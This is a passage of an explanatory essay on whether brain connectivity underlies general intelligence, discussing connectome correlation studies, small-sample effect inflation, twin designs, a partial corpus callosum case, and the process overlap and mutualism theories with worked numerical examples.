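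Between 40% and 53% of the connections were significantly related to g, depending on the measure, and they were spread across the whole brain. The frontal and parietal regions in Jung and Haier's theory were prominent, but so were regions outside the original theory, such as the insula and the thalamus. This suggests that the theory was partly right but its network was too narrow. Statistical significance is little evidence that any one connection is important, because in a sample of 18,642 people a correlation of only about 0.015 is significant.

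Buchanan and colleagues also emphasise that significant connections within a hemisphere outnumbered those between hemispheres by more than four to one. This is weak evidence that links within a hemisphere matter more, because most of the difference comes from the connections included in their map, which had 647 within hemispheres and 166 between them, a ratio of 3.9 to one.

Small studies tend to report much larger effects. Yadav and Purushotham (2025), in *Cortical Structure in Nodes of the Default Mode Network Estimates General Intelligence*, scanned 44 adults and found correlations as strong as −0.52 between g and the thickness of the brain's outer layer in certain regions. With so few people, a correlation usually has to reach about 0.3 to be significant, so published results from small studies often overstate the true effect. Thickness also describes the regions themselves rather than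 the connections between them.

Researchers can also measure how closely a brain's activity follows its physical wiring. *Structural-functional brain network coupling during cognitive demand reveals intelligence-relevant communication strategies* (2025) reports that the whole-brain average of this measure was related to g only in scans taken while people did an emotion task. In every other condition, the correlation was 0.11 or less. Separate values for different regions predicted intelligence scores in every condition except a movement task. A whole-brain average may therefore hide opposite effects in different regions, which could also help explain the null result for global efficiency.

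### Why healthy brains may hide the importance of connections

Health, education and genes can affect both brain connections and g, so a correlation between the two does not show that the connections cause g. *Genetic contribution to intrinsic functional connectivity underlying general intelligence* (2025) tested whether a model trained on one twin's brain connections could predict the other twin's g. The model succeeded with identical twins but not with fraternal ones. This is consistent with genes influencing both connections and intelligence, but identical twins also have more similar g scores than fraternal twins, so any stable feature of their brains might show the same pattern.

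A more basic limit is that scans of healthy people can detect the effect of a connection only if that connection varies between them. BT, the patient who kept about a tenth of his corpus callosum, did well on simple tests that patients with complete cuts failed. If a tenth of the fibres is enough for such tasks, healthy people all have far more than they need, and differences in their fibre counts would not predict their scores. A study of healthy people could therefore find no correlation between a connection and test scores, even if losing that connection completely would be serious.

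A feature that distinguishes people with high scores from people with average scores may have little to do with what lets humans reason at all, so a large correlation between g and brain wiring would not prove that integration is essential to general intelligence. The small correlations found are also poor evidence that integration is unimportant.

### General intelligence without a single cause

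Researchers looking for the brain basis of g often assume that g corresponds to something in each person, such as efficient wiring. Two theories explain how g could arise without any single cause.

In their 2016 process overlap theory, Kovacs and Conway argue that every mental test requires several processes, and that tests correlate because they share some of them, especially the executive processes that control attention. Suppose there are three unrelated processes, A, B and C, which vary equally between people. One test adds up a person's scores on A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C. Each pair of tests then has a correlation of 0.5, and a statistician would find a strong g factor, even though no process contributes to all three tests.

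As a simplified example of the executive bottleneck described earlier, suppose that

chance of success = executive score × specific score

A person with an executive score of 0.5 and a vocabulary score of 0.9 answers 45% of verbal questions correctly. A perfect vocabulary score would raise this only to 50%, while an executive score of 0.9 would raise it to 81%. Integration therefore matters in this theory mainly through control, and weak control limits performance on many tasks. This fits the experiments on matrix problems and neglected rules, in which people had the specific knowledge they needed but did not use it at the right time.

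Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, mutualism, in 2006. They suggested that abilities start out largely independent and help one another grow. A child with a good memory learns more words, for example, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to remember new information. In their model, each ability eventually settles at a level given by

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the final level of ability i, Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps it. The sum runs over all the other abilities.

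Suppose a person has two abilities that would each reach 10 alone, and each adds 0.2 times its own level to the other. Both then settle at 12.5, because 10 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 12.5. If the levels that people would reach without this help vary independently and by the same amount, the final abilities correlate at about 0.38, so a g factor appears even though the two abilities have no common cause.

Integration has a different role in this model, where the links help build the abilities over many years. This is more like training components jointly than exchanging messages between finished ones. The theory does not predict how badly an adult would perform on a particular task if one of those links suddenly failed.

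In the simplest version of the model, the links are equally strong in everyone, so people's scores differ only because their starting limits differ. Even a scan that measured the links perfectly would show no relation between link strength and g. Yet without the links, both abilities in the example would fall from 12.5 to 10 and would no longer be correlated.
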